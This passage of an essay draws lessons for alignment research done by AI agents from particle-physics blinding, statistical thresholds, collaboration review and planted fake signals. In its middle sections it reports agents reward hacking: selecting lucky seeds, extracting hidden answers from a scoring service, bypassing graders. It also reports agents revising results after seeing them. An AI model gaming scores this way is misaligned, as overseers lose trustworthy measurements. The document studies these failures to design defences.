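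2. They develop the method on simulated events and on control data, which are real events that fall outside the region or fail one of the requirements for a signal. They also estimate how many ordinary events will land in the region anyway.
3. They freeze the selection rules and the background estimate.
4. Colleagues check the frozen analysis and approve the reveal, or unblinding.
5. They open the region and report what is in it.

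According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, this "hidden signal box" is now standard in searches for rare decays. For the last step, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) requires the collaboration to accept whatever comes out without changing any step of the analysis. Some teams first look at a small part of the real data to avoid big surprises later, but the analysis is fully blind only if they leave that part out of the final result.

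### A clock with a secret frequency

In a precision measurement, physicists can hide the answer by adding an unknown offset to it. They can't hide a signal region because every event contributes to the answer.

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how strongly a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a magnet. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory by 2.4 parts per million, so everyone knew which answer would be exciting. The team stored muons in a magnetic ring and detected the particles they decayed into. The rate at which high-energy decay particles hit the detectors rises and falls at a frequency that depends on the muon's magnetism. The detectors timed these hits with a clock that nominally ran at 40 megahertz.

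The Fermilab muon g-2 experiment hid the exact frequency of its clock from the analysts. The clock was nominally 40 megahertz but ran at somewhere between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, 2026). This offset of 25 to 75 parts per million was at least ten times the disagreement with theory, so the analysts could check everything about their data except whether the result agreed with anyone's expectation. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), only two people knew the true frequency, both from outside the collaboration. Other outsiders inspected the locked clock crate every week.

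A second offset kept the analysts from nudging their results toward one another's. Each of the five teams working on the frequency chose a phrase, which a program turned into a shift of up to about 24 parts per million in either direction that the team could not see. Once the teams had finished and independent reviewers had examined the work, all the teams switched to one common shift, still unknown, and compared their results. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) reports that, for the experiment's first batch of data, the collaboration removed the common shift and revealed the clock frequency only after deciding to publish.

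### What blinding misses

A systematic error shifts results the same way each time and does not shrink with more data. Blinding does not protect against a systematic error that is present throughout.

In the muon experiment, two low-energy particles sometimes hit a detector so close together that they looked like one high-energy particle. This happened more often early in each measurement, when the ring held more muons, and would have biased the measured frequency without a correction. Blinding would not have protected an analyst who forgot the correction. Using different methods gave better protection, because one of the four ways the teams reconstructed the hits used only the total energy in the detector and so did not need this correction. But all five teams relied on the same detectors, so a fault in those could have misled all of them.

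*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) warns that blinding can also hinder the search for systematic errors and hide unexpected events. In one case, physicists found a signal only after hearing that a CERN experiment had detected one. It "could have been seen on the first day", the physicist B. Richter recalled. The evidence for the bias is also weaker than it may appear. Historical plots show some accepted values jumping suddenly, but the jumps coincide with large gains in accuracy, so better techniques may explain them.

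Practice is uneven too. According to *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021), published papers often don't explain how strictly the physicists kept the signal region hidden, even though many treat blinding as official policy. Readers of those papers can't tell how strict the procedure was.

### The bump at 750 GeV

Even a properly blinded analysis can produce a false signal by chance. In 2015 two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, recorded pairs of photons from proton collisions. Physicists plotted the number of pairs at each combined mass. Known processes give a smoothly falling curve, and a new particle that decays into two photons would add a bump at its mass.

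Both collaborations saw a bump near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Physicists measure how surprising a bump is in sigmas, or standard deviations from what they expect without a new particle. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reported up to 3.9 sigma. *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2016) reported 3.4 sigma. CMS had fixed its selection rules before anyone inspected the masses in the search region.

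At one mass chosen beforehand, chance produces an upward fluctuation of at least 3.9 sigma about once in 21,000 tries. But ATLAS hadn't chosen 750 GeV beforehand. It had scanned a wide range of masses and widths, and a bump anywhere in that range would have attracted attention. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They distinguish the local significance, which treats the bump's location as known in advance, from the global significance, which accounts for the chance of a bump at least as strong anywhere in the search.

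| | Local significance | Chance at one fixed place | Global significance | Chance anywhere in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9 sigma | 1 in 21,000 | 2.1 sigma | 1 in 56 |
| CMS | 3.4 sigma | 1 in 3,000 | 1.6 sigma | 1 in 18 |

The search made a chance bump of that size several hundred times more likely for ATLAS. Bumps at about the same mass in two detectors were more interesting than either result alone, but CMS called its own excess "modest" and said more data were needed.

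In 2016, CMS collected about four times as much data as the year before, kept the same selection rules, and found no excess near 750 GeV, as it reported in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016). Its largest bump was now at about 620 GeV and had a global significance below one sigma. ATLAS found nothing significant either, according to *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016).

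### Why physicists wait for five sigma

By convention, particle physicists do not claim a discovery below five sigma, which means a chance of about one in 3.5 million that background alone would produce a signal at least that strong. Journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything less (Lyons, 2013, *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*).

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the argument to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. Experimenters were then looking for new particles as bumps in thousands of plots, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would make hundreds of them reach three sigma and several reach four every year, but would produce a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld also warned that, with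 "a little enthusiasm", an experimenter could easily turn a fluctuation of two or three sigma into one of four or five by making choices after seeing the data.

G. Lynch's program GAME tested how well physicists could judge bumps by eye. It hid an experimenter's real plot among a hundred plots simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated plots significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

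Physicists can now estimate the effect of a search within one analysis by running the whole search on many simulated datasets that contain no new particle. They still have to judge which other searches to count. A student may count only the masses in one search, while the head of a laboratory might count every search at every experiment there, which makes the same bump less remarkable. Grosso and colleagues ask physicists to state which definition they used. They also propose applying the five-sigma rule to the global significance, because the rule's wide margin would still be needed to cover the searches nobody counts. The genome-wide threshold in genetics rests on a similar correction, but geneticists can count their tests much more easily.

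The high threshold also allows for mistakes. If physicists have underestimated a dominant systematic error by a factor of two, an apparent four-sigma result is really two sigma. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives this as one reason for the high threshold, but concludes that the same threshold should not apply to every analysis, because the risk varies so much between experiments.

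### The best of a hundred runs

The same arithmetic applies to agents that try many methods. Suppose each test of a useless method has a 1% chance of a false alarm. After 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) makes the same point about a plot with 100 bins, where a result at the 1% level in some bin is "pretty likely" even if the data are random.

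Choosing the highest score causes a related problem. Suppose an agent trains 100 equally good models whose scores differ only because of random choices in training. If the scores follow a bell curve with a true average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 2, the best will score about 55, or 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Repeating that run with new random choices would probably give a score of about 50. The best of 1,000 models would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so using more computing power raises the reported score without improving the models.

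*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical defence. Agents searched for a better neural network to reconstruct electric currents from maps of magnetic fields. Before the search, the researchers tested the scoring program on cases with known answers and froze both the program and the goal so the agents could not alter them. An agent then measured how much the score varied with the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, and found a spread of under 1%. It accepted a new design only if the improvement clearly exceeded that spread with three seeds. The final network's error was about 33% lower than the published network's, far more than luck with seeds could explain. However, repeating a run with new seeds does not help if the method has adapted to the test data, because every repeat uses the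 same data.

### How agents gamed their scores

Anthropic's April study, which let agents submit predictions without limit, shows how far such adaptation can go. Wen and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking besides the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data.

One agent selected models for luck by training with many random seeds, keeping the model with the best test score, using it to train the next generation, and repeating the process. Agents also used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden answers from how their scores changed between submissions. On the coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge, bypassing both the weak teacher and the strong student. When the researchers noticed such tricks, they patched the environment, and the agents found new ones. No practical limit on submissions prevented the same hacks, because the agents budgeted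 their submissions more carefully.

A correction for the number of attempts can account for luck if the attempts are counted, but it can't correct the scores of an agent that has learned some of the answers. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. In their own tests on mathematics and coding, they allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Those tests gave much better evidence than the original score, but they were not blind, because someone tuning the settings can look at the results and try again.

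### A blinding procedure for agents

Physicists have already adapted blinding to AI agents. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called JFC ("Just Furnish Context"). A person supplies a short description of a measurement. Agents then plan it, write the code, analyse archived collider data and draft the report, while other agents review each stage.

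The agents first define what must stay hidden. They then build the analysis on simulated data, adding artificial signals to check that the method recovers them. Next they run it on a random 10% of the real data in the signal region. Random error is about three times as large in this sample as in the full data, so the agents can find technical faults without learning much about the final answer.

JFC then waits for a person's decision. The person receives a draft report, the results from the 10% sample and a checklist that includes the background estimate, the uncertainties and the agents' reviews. They can approve the reveal, request changes or halt the project. If they request changes, the agents return to the 10% stage and go through another review. The agents may analyse the full data only after approval.

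This is a sensible order, but the blinding has gaps. JFC instructs its agents never to open the signal region early, but Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that agents often ignore instructions buried in a long context. The final step also uses the complete dataset, including the 10% already seen, so by the stricter definition the analysis is not fully blind.

A measurement of the Higgs boson shows another gap. An agent was measuring how often the particle decays in a certain way, on a scale where 1 is the rate theory predicts. Its first result on the full data was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then noticed that it had used a rough estimate of the largest background, even though it had already measured that background directly. Using the measured value changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. The change was an improvement, and it was small compared with the uncertainty. But the agent made it after seeing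 the first result, and it moved the result closer to theory, so nobody can be sure the agent would have looked as hard for a mistake if the first result had been 1.

The agent may also have known what answer to expect, because CMS had already published a value of 1.01 for the same kind of decay. Hiding the data does not hide that value, but a secret offset, like the one in the muon experiment, would have kept the agent from seeing how close its own result was to it.

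### Who holds the data, who looks and who approves

An alignment programme must first choose who holds the hidden data. In the muon experiment, the people who knew the secret had no part in the analysis. But in Anthropic's August study, the researchers used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the benchmarks were no longer a clean test of the methods they chose. An alignment programme could give its final test data to a separate group, which would run the frozen method and return only the result. The data should also be new, because public benchmarks may be in a model's training data.

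A secret offset would help less in alignment research than in physics. It prevents researchers from steering toward a particular number, but an agent trying to raise a score only needs to know whether one version scores higher than another, and adding the same offset to both doesn't change the difference. Hiding which model received the treatment would be a closer equivalent. For example, an agent grading conversations for deception could receive them from treated and untreated models in random order, while someone else keeps the record of which model produced each one.

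The programme must also decide how many times agents may look at the results. Physicists who repeatedly check a growing dataset raise their risk of a false alarm, but only modestly with a five-sigma threshold, partly because they analyse the data in a few large batches. Agents run a greater risk because they usually change the method between looks, and each look helps them fit the next version to the test. Clinical researchers plan a small number of looks in advance and divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm among them. With a total risk of 5% and five looks, the simplest division allows 1% for each. The limit should cover all the agents together, because a score that one agent posts to a shared forum can guide everyone else's next attempt.

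Someone must then approve the reveal. The muon collaboration required a unanimous decision, and JFC requires one person's consent, but people could not seriously consider a separate request for each of the 1,601 methods in the August study. For machine-learning searches that look for anything unusual, Grosso and colleagues suggest that physicists treat the search as screening and follow up a promising anomaly with a targeted test on independent data. Alignment agents could likewise explore freely on open data, where they and their supervisors can read everything and notice surprises. Only the few methods that might support a safety claim would then need human approval. The approver should see the frozen code, the number of earlier attempts and a prewritten statement of what result would count as failure.

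If an agent finds a real bug after the reveal, the programme should fix it and publish the results from before and after the fix, with the reason for the change. It should then test the corrected method on unused data.

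## Passing a result through staged internal review

Permission to unblind is one of several approvals a physics result needs before a collaboration releases it. People who did not do the work examine the result at several stages, and different people decide at each. They have a selfish reason to be thorough, because their names will be on the paper.

### The three-boson paper

In June 2020, CMS submitted its thousandth paper, which reported the first observation of a rare process in which a collision produces three massive bosons. Each is a W or Z particle, which carry the weak nuclear force. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* traces the work from the first idea to the journal, through the stages that CMS described in a 2011 guide.

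Physicists begin an analysis by proposing it to the conveners, who coordinate one of the working groups and decide whether the analysis goes ahead. CMS lists the accepted topics in a database, along with the people working on each one. Any member can search the database and offer to join.

Hannsjörg Weber, a postdoctoral researcher at Fermilab, and a few colleagues got this approval easily, but their first full analysis was not sensitive enough to detect the process. They built a new tool for picking out the right collisions, put it through CMS's quality control, and joined a group at Northwestern University interested in the same physics. They still could not detect the process, and CMS published the search in March 2019 as its 899th paper. They then expanded the search from three W bosons to include the Z as well, took on groups from Caltech and a French laboratory, and spent nine months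 on a more sophisticated analysis.

Once conveners are satisfied with an analysis, they call a pre-approval meeting. The authors must open their work to all members at least a week beforehand. One of them presents it at the meeting, and the discussion can get heated. Around this time, the Physics Coordinator and the chair of the Publications Committee appoint an internal review committee, usually three members from outside the author team. After pre-approval, this committee takes over responsibility for the analysis from the working group. Weber's team went through several rounds of questions from the conveners and the committee before getting permission to unblind, and they saw the signal a few hours later.

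Next, CMS as a whole decides whether to approve the physics. CMS freezes the documentation when it announces the approval talk, two weeks ahead, so members know they are reading the version that will be discussed. The Physics Coordinator listens for points that need more scrutiny, and the review committee then either recommends approval or asks for more work. If the analysis is approved before the paper is finished, CMS can release a summary of it for a conference.

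In the collaboration-wide review, which may overlap with the approval process, every member who will sign the paper receives the draft and may comment on it. When Weber's team reached this stage, colleagues who did not specialize in the paper's area of physics kept making comments based on the same misconception, and the team realized that the results allowed "a misleading interpretation that we had not considered". The earlier reviewers knew the subject well and probably took the intended meaning for granted. The team answered every comment, reworked the text, and went through another month of intense review.

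The last stage is the final reading, in which the authors, the review committee and others go through the entire text. The Publications Committee then approves and freezes the paper and sends it to a journal. The Physics Coordinator decides separately whether a result is fit to show outside the CMS Collaboration, while the Publications Committee steers its publication. The whole review of the three-boson paper took four months.

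According to the 2011 guide, CMS's internal review is thorough enough that no journal would reject a CMS paper, and journals publish most of them without major changes. This is only modest evidence that the papers are right, because journal referees cannot rerun the analysis.

### Who actually reads the draft

Inviting thousands of people to comment does not ensure that anyone reads the paper carefully, and according to the 2011 guide, not everyone looks at everything. So CMS also assigns drafts to particular institutes. CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews* describes how one institute handles these reviews, which come up every four to six weeks. Two volunteers collect comments from their group. In the second week of the review period, one volunteer presents the paper at a group meeting while the other takes notes.

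The group separates small corrections from more substantial points about the analysis and its presentation, and concentrates on the substantial points because authors already receive many small corrections, some of which contradict one another. Its style guide also recommends asking whether "we" have considered a problem, rather than whether "you" have, which suits a paper that the reviewers will also sign.

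AI agents could easily generate thousands of small corrections to every draft. An alignment programme that let all its agents comment on its drafts would need a similar way to separate substantial points from small corrections, and would have to make specific reviewers responsible for each draft.

### Variations at other collaborations

The other large experiments at CERN use the same steps in a different order. *A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure at ATLAS, and ALICE (2021) describes the one at ALICE, which studies collisions of heavy nuclei.

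| | CMS | ATLAS | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the review committee forms | Around pre-approval | At the start | Once a working draft exists |
| Circulation to all members | Once | Twice | Twice, for two weeks and then one |
| Final approval inside the collaboration | Publications Committee | Publication Committee chair, then the Spokesperson | Review committee and editorial board |

The timing of the committee matters most. At ATLAS, an Editorial Board exists before the authors write their first draft, so it can object to a plan while the plan is still easy to change. A committee formed later can judge the work without having been involved in it, but may find a fundamental flaw only after the authors have spent years on it. An organization using agents can get both benefits by assigning one reviewer to the plan and a new one to the finished result, which takes few extra resources.

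ALICE expects major comments in the first circulation and mostly minor ones in the second. Three to five institutes also have to submit reviews during the first. If the authors are still making significant changes in the second circulation, there may be further rounds. Without this rule, an error introduced during revision could escape review. ATLAS has software that checks formatting, author lists and the journal's proofs, which leaves its members more time for the physics.

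Genomics consortia often analyse data that other groups collected, so they give those groups a say in publication. TOPMed (Trans-Omics for Precision Medicine), an American programme, combines genetic data from many existing health studies. It required documented approval from each study's publication committee before its flagship paper could be submitted to TOPMed's own publications committee and to *Nature*. A paper on red blood cells could go to TOPMed's committee two weeks after the draft was sent to the studies, as one of its authors explained in an e-mail to Robert Kaplan, who was helping with one study's review. Authors must also confirm on TOPMed's submission form that they have approval for every dataset in the paper.

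One contributor, the Cardiovascular Health Study, normally sends a draft to reviewers chosen by expertise and then to a steering committee, as shown in a ten-step chart from CHS (2013). But the requirements collected by TOPMed allow consortium papers a shorter review of seven to ten days, in which the submitting author is the primary reviewer. The author must ensure that the paper represents the study correctly, describes the genetic exclusions adequately, includes or excludes the minority cohort properly, and matches the original proposal.

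An author is a poor judge of their own analysis, so this shortcut is reasonable only because other people review the science. Still, checking whether a paper matches its proposal is useful and takes little effort. A reviewer needs very little expertise to notice that an agent set out to reduce deception but reported an improvement in politeness.

### A review panel made of agents

JFC, the framework in which agents analyse archived collider data, copies this system with AI reviewers. Moreno and colleagues divided the work into phases, from choosing a strategy to writing the final report. At the end of each phase, the agents must produce a written document that passes review before the next phase can start. Each reviewer starts as a fresh process with no memory of earlier work. The panel has these roles:

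- The physics reviewer acts as a senior colleague from outside the team. It receives only the original request and the document under review. JFC withholds the methodology, the checklists and all earlier reviews.
- The critical reviewer receives the rules and applies them systematically. It also compares the work with earlier phases to see whether anything has become worse, and asks what a competing group would have that this analysis lacks.
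- The constructive reviewer looks for clearer explanations, further cross-checks and better methods.
- The plot validator runs programmed tests on the figures and the numbers behind them.
- Two other reviewers check that the cited papers exist and that the final document displays correctly.

Reviewers grade each problem as blocking, important or minor. Some faults that the plot validator finds are red flags, which automatically count as blocking. They include a negative number of events, an efficiency above 100%, a prediction with no uncertainty, and a fit that failed to converge. An agent called the arbiter reads all the reviews and the document, resolves disagreements and may add problems that everyone else missed, but it may not downgrade a red flag. This restriction is sensible because a language model can probably produce a plausible excuse for almost any anomaly, and an arbiter might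 accept it.

The arbiter then gives one of three verdicts. PASS means that no blocking problems or unresolved important problems remain. ITERATE sends the work back for repairs within the same phase, and the agents must address every blocking problem before they can continue. ESCALATE means that the problem needs human judgement or changes to an earlier phase.

Withholding the checklist from the physics reviewer is the most interesting choice, because reviewers with a checklist tend to find the problems its writers expected. The physics reviewer also doesn't see the earlier reviews, which it might otherwise simply agree with. But JFC has no counterpart to the non-specialists who misread the three-boson draft, since even the physics reviewer is supposed to judge as an expert. An alignment programme could ask people from other fields to read a result and write down what they think it shows.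 If their answers differ from what the authors meant, the text needs work. An agent could attempt the same task, but it may have too much background in the subject to misread the text as an outsider would.

The author agents, the reviewers and the arbiter all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots that neither rearranging their roles nor withholding information from a reviewer can remove.

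JFC also varies the intensity of review by phase. Most of the scrutiny comes before anyone knows the answer, much as in a human collaboration. A large panel reviews the statistical method and the partial reveal, after which a person decides whether the agents may see the full data. Only the critical reviewer and the plot validator examine the result right after the full reveal. The large panel returns for the final report.

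### What the panel caught and missed

The main test consisted of six analyses. Five used data from ALEPH, a detector at the electron-positron collider that preceded the Large Hadron Collider, and one used data from CMS. Moreno and colleagues could compare nine of the resulting numbers with published values, and eight agreed to within two sigma.

The exception was the width of the Z boson, a quantity related to how quickly the particle decays, which came out 3.4 sigma too low. If the stated uncertainties were correct, at least one of nine independent results would be that far off by chance only about 0.6% of the time. In their report, the agents traced the problem to a selection that kept a different share of events at energies away from the Z boson's peak than at the peak. Physicists work out the width largely by comparing the number of collisions at those energies with the number at the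 peak, so failing to correct fully for this difference changes the answer. The agents had found the likely cause, but the wrong value remained in the result.

The eight successes are less impressive than they sound. Some results agreed with the reference partly because their uncertainties were large. The agents' value for the strength of the strong nuclear force was almost 10% too low, but its uncertainty was about 17%. Their uncertainty on the Higgs measurement was nearly three times the published one. For the ALEPH analyses, the agents could also search the experiment's published papers, so they may have seen some of the values they were trying to reproduce.

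One analysis measured the Lund jet plane, a map of the angles and momenta at which a spray of particles splits. Nobody had measured it in electron-positron collisions before, so there was no published value to match. The first draft claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers found that the result only seemed significant because the analysis oversimplified how systematic errors vary together. They forced a revision, and the claim does not appear in the final report. A similar overclaim would be very damaging in alignment research, where someone might report that a model is safe after mistakenly treating five related tests as independent.

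A faulty test in the Higgs analysis is more worrying. The agents had written their own goodness-of-fit test, which measures how well a statistical model describes the data, but had implemented it wrongly. It made every fit look almost perfect, with values around 0.99 on a scale where low values mean a poor fit. When an agent replaced it with the standard test, the main fit scored 0.065 and narrowly passed. Moreno and colleagues describe a very poor fit as a red flag, but not a suspiciously good one. A reviewer should therefore ask to see a test fail on a case where it ought to fail before trusting a pass.

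The agents' most characteristic fault was what Moreno and colleagues call "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment". They found problems in their own work and described them honestly in the report, but often did not fix them. Some fixes would have needed another study of about the same size, and JFC had no way to make the agents carry them out. At CMS, a review committee can ask for more work and withhold approval until the authors have done it. JFC's reviewers seem to have accepted an honest paragraph about limitations too readily. An alignment programme could require authors to fix each problem they find, show that it is too small to matter, or pass it to a person.

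The panel also missed some simple errors. Despite a long list of checks on figures, some plots in the final reports were "fully nonsensical". Moreno and colleagues suggest that agents still struggle to inspect images, particularly in large numbers. They also point out that collaborations keep their internal reviews private, so models have probably never seen how experienced physicists find the typical faults in an analysis. An alignment organization could save its best human reviews and give them to its AI reviewers as examples.

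These results show that agents can catch serious mistakes in one another's work, but not how often they do. Moreno and colleagues chose the reviewers and the number of rounds by rule of thumb, without comparing different panels. They also examined only two of the analyses closely.

The process is at least cheap. A complete analysis, including all reviews, took about ten hours on a subscription costing roughly $200 a month, and a phase usually passed after one or two rounds of review.

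### The cost of a slow review

Human review takes far longer, and physicists complain about it. In answers to a European working group on recognition for individual scientists, ATLAS (2020) called its approval and writing process "long and sometimes painful". Students and postdoctoral researchers may leave ATLAS before the paper appears. ATLAS was reviewing the procedure at the time. To reduce the harm, it already let authors turn a paper into a conference note at an intermediate stage, let students include unpublished results in their theses, and encouraged smaller papers that take less time to publish.

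CLAS, a collaboration at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia, has similar complaints about how long its committees take. *Analysis Review Process* (Armstrong, 2026), presented at the collaboration's June meeting, proposes that reviewers enter each question separately in GitLab, a system programmers use to track changes. The author would see each question at once and respond with a specific change, which a reviewer would check before closing the question. A committee could then often finish reviewing a complete analysis in one round, because the author would not have to wait for a full set of comments. This would also leave a record linking every objection to the change that answered it. The process is still a proposal, but it would suit AI agents well. They can answer a question within minutes, so most of the delay would come from waiting for a person to read something.

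Agents do not have contracts that run out, but delay would still do harm in alignment research. If a developer is already deploying a model, a fix that spends four months in review leaves users exposed to the fault all that time. The organization may need a fast procedure for urgent repairs, with a full review afterwards.

ATLAS also acknowledged that approval can take especially long when authors use an unfamiliar technical method, and that this may discourage people from trying new ones. Similarly, if developers train agents on whether their work passes review, the agents might learn to choose whatever method reviewers find easiest to approve. This would harm alignment research, because some of the methods that worked in Anthropic's April study were ones the researchers had expected to fail.

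### Do fixed procedures make agents worse?

Agents in the same study did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, which is a more direct objection. Wen and colleagues blame the rigid steps, which pushed agents through planning and into a full experiment even when an idea depended on an untested assumption. Agents without the workflow first designed a quick, small test of the assumption and committed to full training only if it held. The comparison comes from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale, but they saw the same pattern many times.

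A defender of staged review could reply that an organization can check results by strict rules while leaving the research itself free. The three-boson paper supports this. Nobody at CMS told Weber's team how to find the signal. The team abandoned one approach, built a tool, changed the question and brought in new partners. CMS imposed its rules when the team wanted to use the new tool, unblind the data or publish.

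JFC is weaker evidence because it prescribes the research as well as the review. Its agents choose their own strategy, but they must follow fixed phases and use software from an approved list. These constraints probably do little harm in a standard measurement, where physicists already agree on the order of the steps. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents would do better with fewer instructions, although Moreno and colleagues propose such a comparison.

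The separation is not complete in practice. Wen and colleagues let their agents work freely and strictly controlled only the scoring, and the agents reward hacked. To catch that, reviewers have to look at how an agent obtained its result, so the agent must keep records and submit its code. If the final test is blind, the agent must also freeze its method beforehand. These requirements restrict the research, but much less than a fixed sequence of steps would. An agent can still explore in any order, as long as it does not touch the reserved data or the scoring program.

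The reply therefore mostly holds. Wen and colleagues' observations are evidence against telling agents how to search for an idea, but not against withholding a result until someone has checked it.

### 720 reviews a day

A harder problem is finding enough reviewers. Suppose an organization runs 100 agent analyses in parallel, and each takes ten hours, as in JFC. It will produce

100 × 24 / 10 = 240 results a day.

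If three people review each result, as on a CMS committee, the organization has to fill 720 review assignments every day.

CMS handles far fewer than this. CERN's online catalogue *CMS Papers* listed 1,394 papers in late March 2025 and 1,526 by mid-June 2026. That is roughly 110 a year, in line with the "more than 100 per year" that CMS (2020) reported when it celebrated its thousandth. With three reviewers each, 110 papers require about 330 committee assignments a year. The 100 agents would create 720 assignments a day, more than two years' worth for CMS. If the 6,000 or so people in CMS shared them equally, each person would get a new one about every eight days, although reviewing a single paper can take months.

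The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a CMS paper usually represents much more work than ten hours of an agent's time. AI reviewers can also do the first round, and their number can grow with the number of authors. But even the single human decision in JFC becomes a burden at this scale. If a person spent one hour on each request to unblind, 240 requests would take 30 people a full working day. An hour is not much time for a JFC report, which is meant to be 50 to 100 pages long.

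Moreno and colleagues think human review is a better bottleneck than programming because physicists are then limited by their ideas and judgement. This is true only if the organization actually withholds results until people have judged them. A company in a hurry might instead give each reviewer less and less time, until approval means very little.

### Sorting results by consequence

People cannot review everything, so an organization has to choose what to have them review. Physicists already do this to some extent. At ATLAS, conference notes and other lesser documents go through only some of the steps required for a journal paper. LHCb, another CERN experiment, has a separate procedure for papers about the performance of its detector and software, in which drafts circulate to members for one week (LHCb, 2025).

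The CLAS proposal contains a better principle for agents, which is to review reusable work more strictly than an ordinary result. Besides reports on a single analysis, Armstrong wants a "Common Analysis Note" for pieces of analysis that others can reuse. Authors would have to supply documentation, code that others can extend, and standard plots that anyone can reproduce from the same inputs. The extra effort makes sense because a mistake in a shared tool affects everything built with it. JFC's faulty goodness-of-fit test affected every fit in one analysis. If the test had been shared, it would have affected every analysis that used it.

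Alignment research should therefore give its strictest review to benchmarks, scoring programs and AI graders, even though they may look like routine engineering. One grader that cannot detect a certain kind of deception could invalidate many results. Reviewers should check these tools, including their code, before any agent relies on them.

The next priority is any result that developers plan to use in training a deployed model or as evidence in an overall safety assessment. These results deserve something close to the full CMS procedure, with frozen documentation, a committee from outside the team and readers from other specialties. All other results could go through AI review alone. The organization would label them as unreviewed by people and have people read a random sample of them.

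How much reviewer time staging saves depends on how many results need full review. If 1% of the 240 daily results did, assigning a three-person committee to each would create about seven assignments a day. At two working days per assignment, the company would need 14 or 15 full-time reviewers. That is feasible for a large company, but it would still have to fully review nearly 900 results a year, eight times as many as CMS publishes. If 10% needed full review, it would need more than 140 reviewers. It could instead promote only as many results as its reviewers can read properly and let the others wait.

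Agents should not decide how important their own results are, since an agent seeking approval has a reason to choose the easiest review route. A safer rule would tie review to how people use a result. Anyone who wanted to cite an unreviewed finding in a safety assessment, or use it to train a deployed model, would first have to request human review. Reviewers would also need a provenance record listing what the finding depends on, because a carefully checked conclusion may rest on fifty earlier experiments that no person has read. They could then decide which of those experiments to examine before approving the finding.

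## Measuring how many errors the review misses

A review committee can't tell how many mistakes it has missed from the ones it has caught. An organization can estimate that number by secretly planting known flaws or false signals and checking whether the reviewers notice them. Physicists call injecting artificial signals into a detector "salting". *A blinding solution for inference from astronomical data* (2019) names two experiments that did this, the dark-matter detector LUX and the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. LIGO's tests covered the whole path from the instrument to a finished paper.

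### The Big Dog

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time that Einstein predicted in 1916. LIGO looks for them with detectors in Washington State and Louisiana. A passing wave changes the distance between a detector's mirrors by less than the width of a proton. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly, and physicists remembered earlier claimed detections that had turned out to be wrong.

In 2009, LIGO and its European partner Virgo gave a small team permission to fake a signal. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, who both worked on the search, describe this in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. About five people knew the secret, and even many senior managers did not. The team could use magnets to move a mirror as a passing gravitational wave would. The fake would then go through the same electronics, software and committees as a real signal. Everyone else knew that there might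 be one fake, several or none, and had promised not to open the data channels that contained the evidence.

On 16 September 2010, the software flagged a strong signal whose frequency rose as physicists expect when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. Nine people discussed it by phone in the middle of the night and requested a search for a flash with robotic telescopes. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog.

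The analysis took six months. According to LIGO's account, the teams estimated that noise would imitate such a signal about once in 7,000 years. The search covered 0.47 years of data, so *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) gives the chance of a false alarm as about 7 in 100,000. Hundreds of members argued over the wording of the discovery paper. Some wanted to claim only "evidence" and others a "detection", and the title they agreed on used both words. A separate Detection Committee then checked everything.

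In March 2011, about 300 members met in Arcadia, California, with another 100 online, and voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce. Jay Marx, the laboratory's director, then opened an envelope and told them that the Big Dog was a fake signal.

The collaboration had passed the test, but the answer in the envelope did not match the paper. The injectors had meant to simulate a neutron star merging with a black hole, not two black holes, and had placed the pair in a different part of the sky. Within hours, members traced the mismatch to two bugs in the injectors' software: an outdated model of the signal and a wrong sign at one detector. Once the analysts accounted for both bugs, they recovered the right values. Anyone who plants errors to test a review needs to check the record of what they planted as carefully as they check the reviewers' answers.

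Kanner and Weinstein think the main benefit was that the collaboration agreed for the first time on how much evidence a discovery needed. The possibility of a fake signal also made members less sure of themselves, whether they hoped for a discovery or thought the detectors were too weak to make one. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, members reused the 2010 checklist, and Kanner and Weinstein remember the first days as surprisingly calm.

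### Two earlier tests

The Big Dog was a loud signal, and one success is little evidence of how often the search would miss a weaker signal. The search had more mixed results with two fake signals from 2007.

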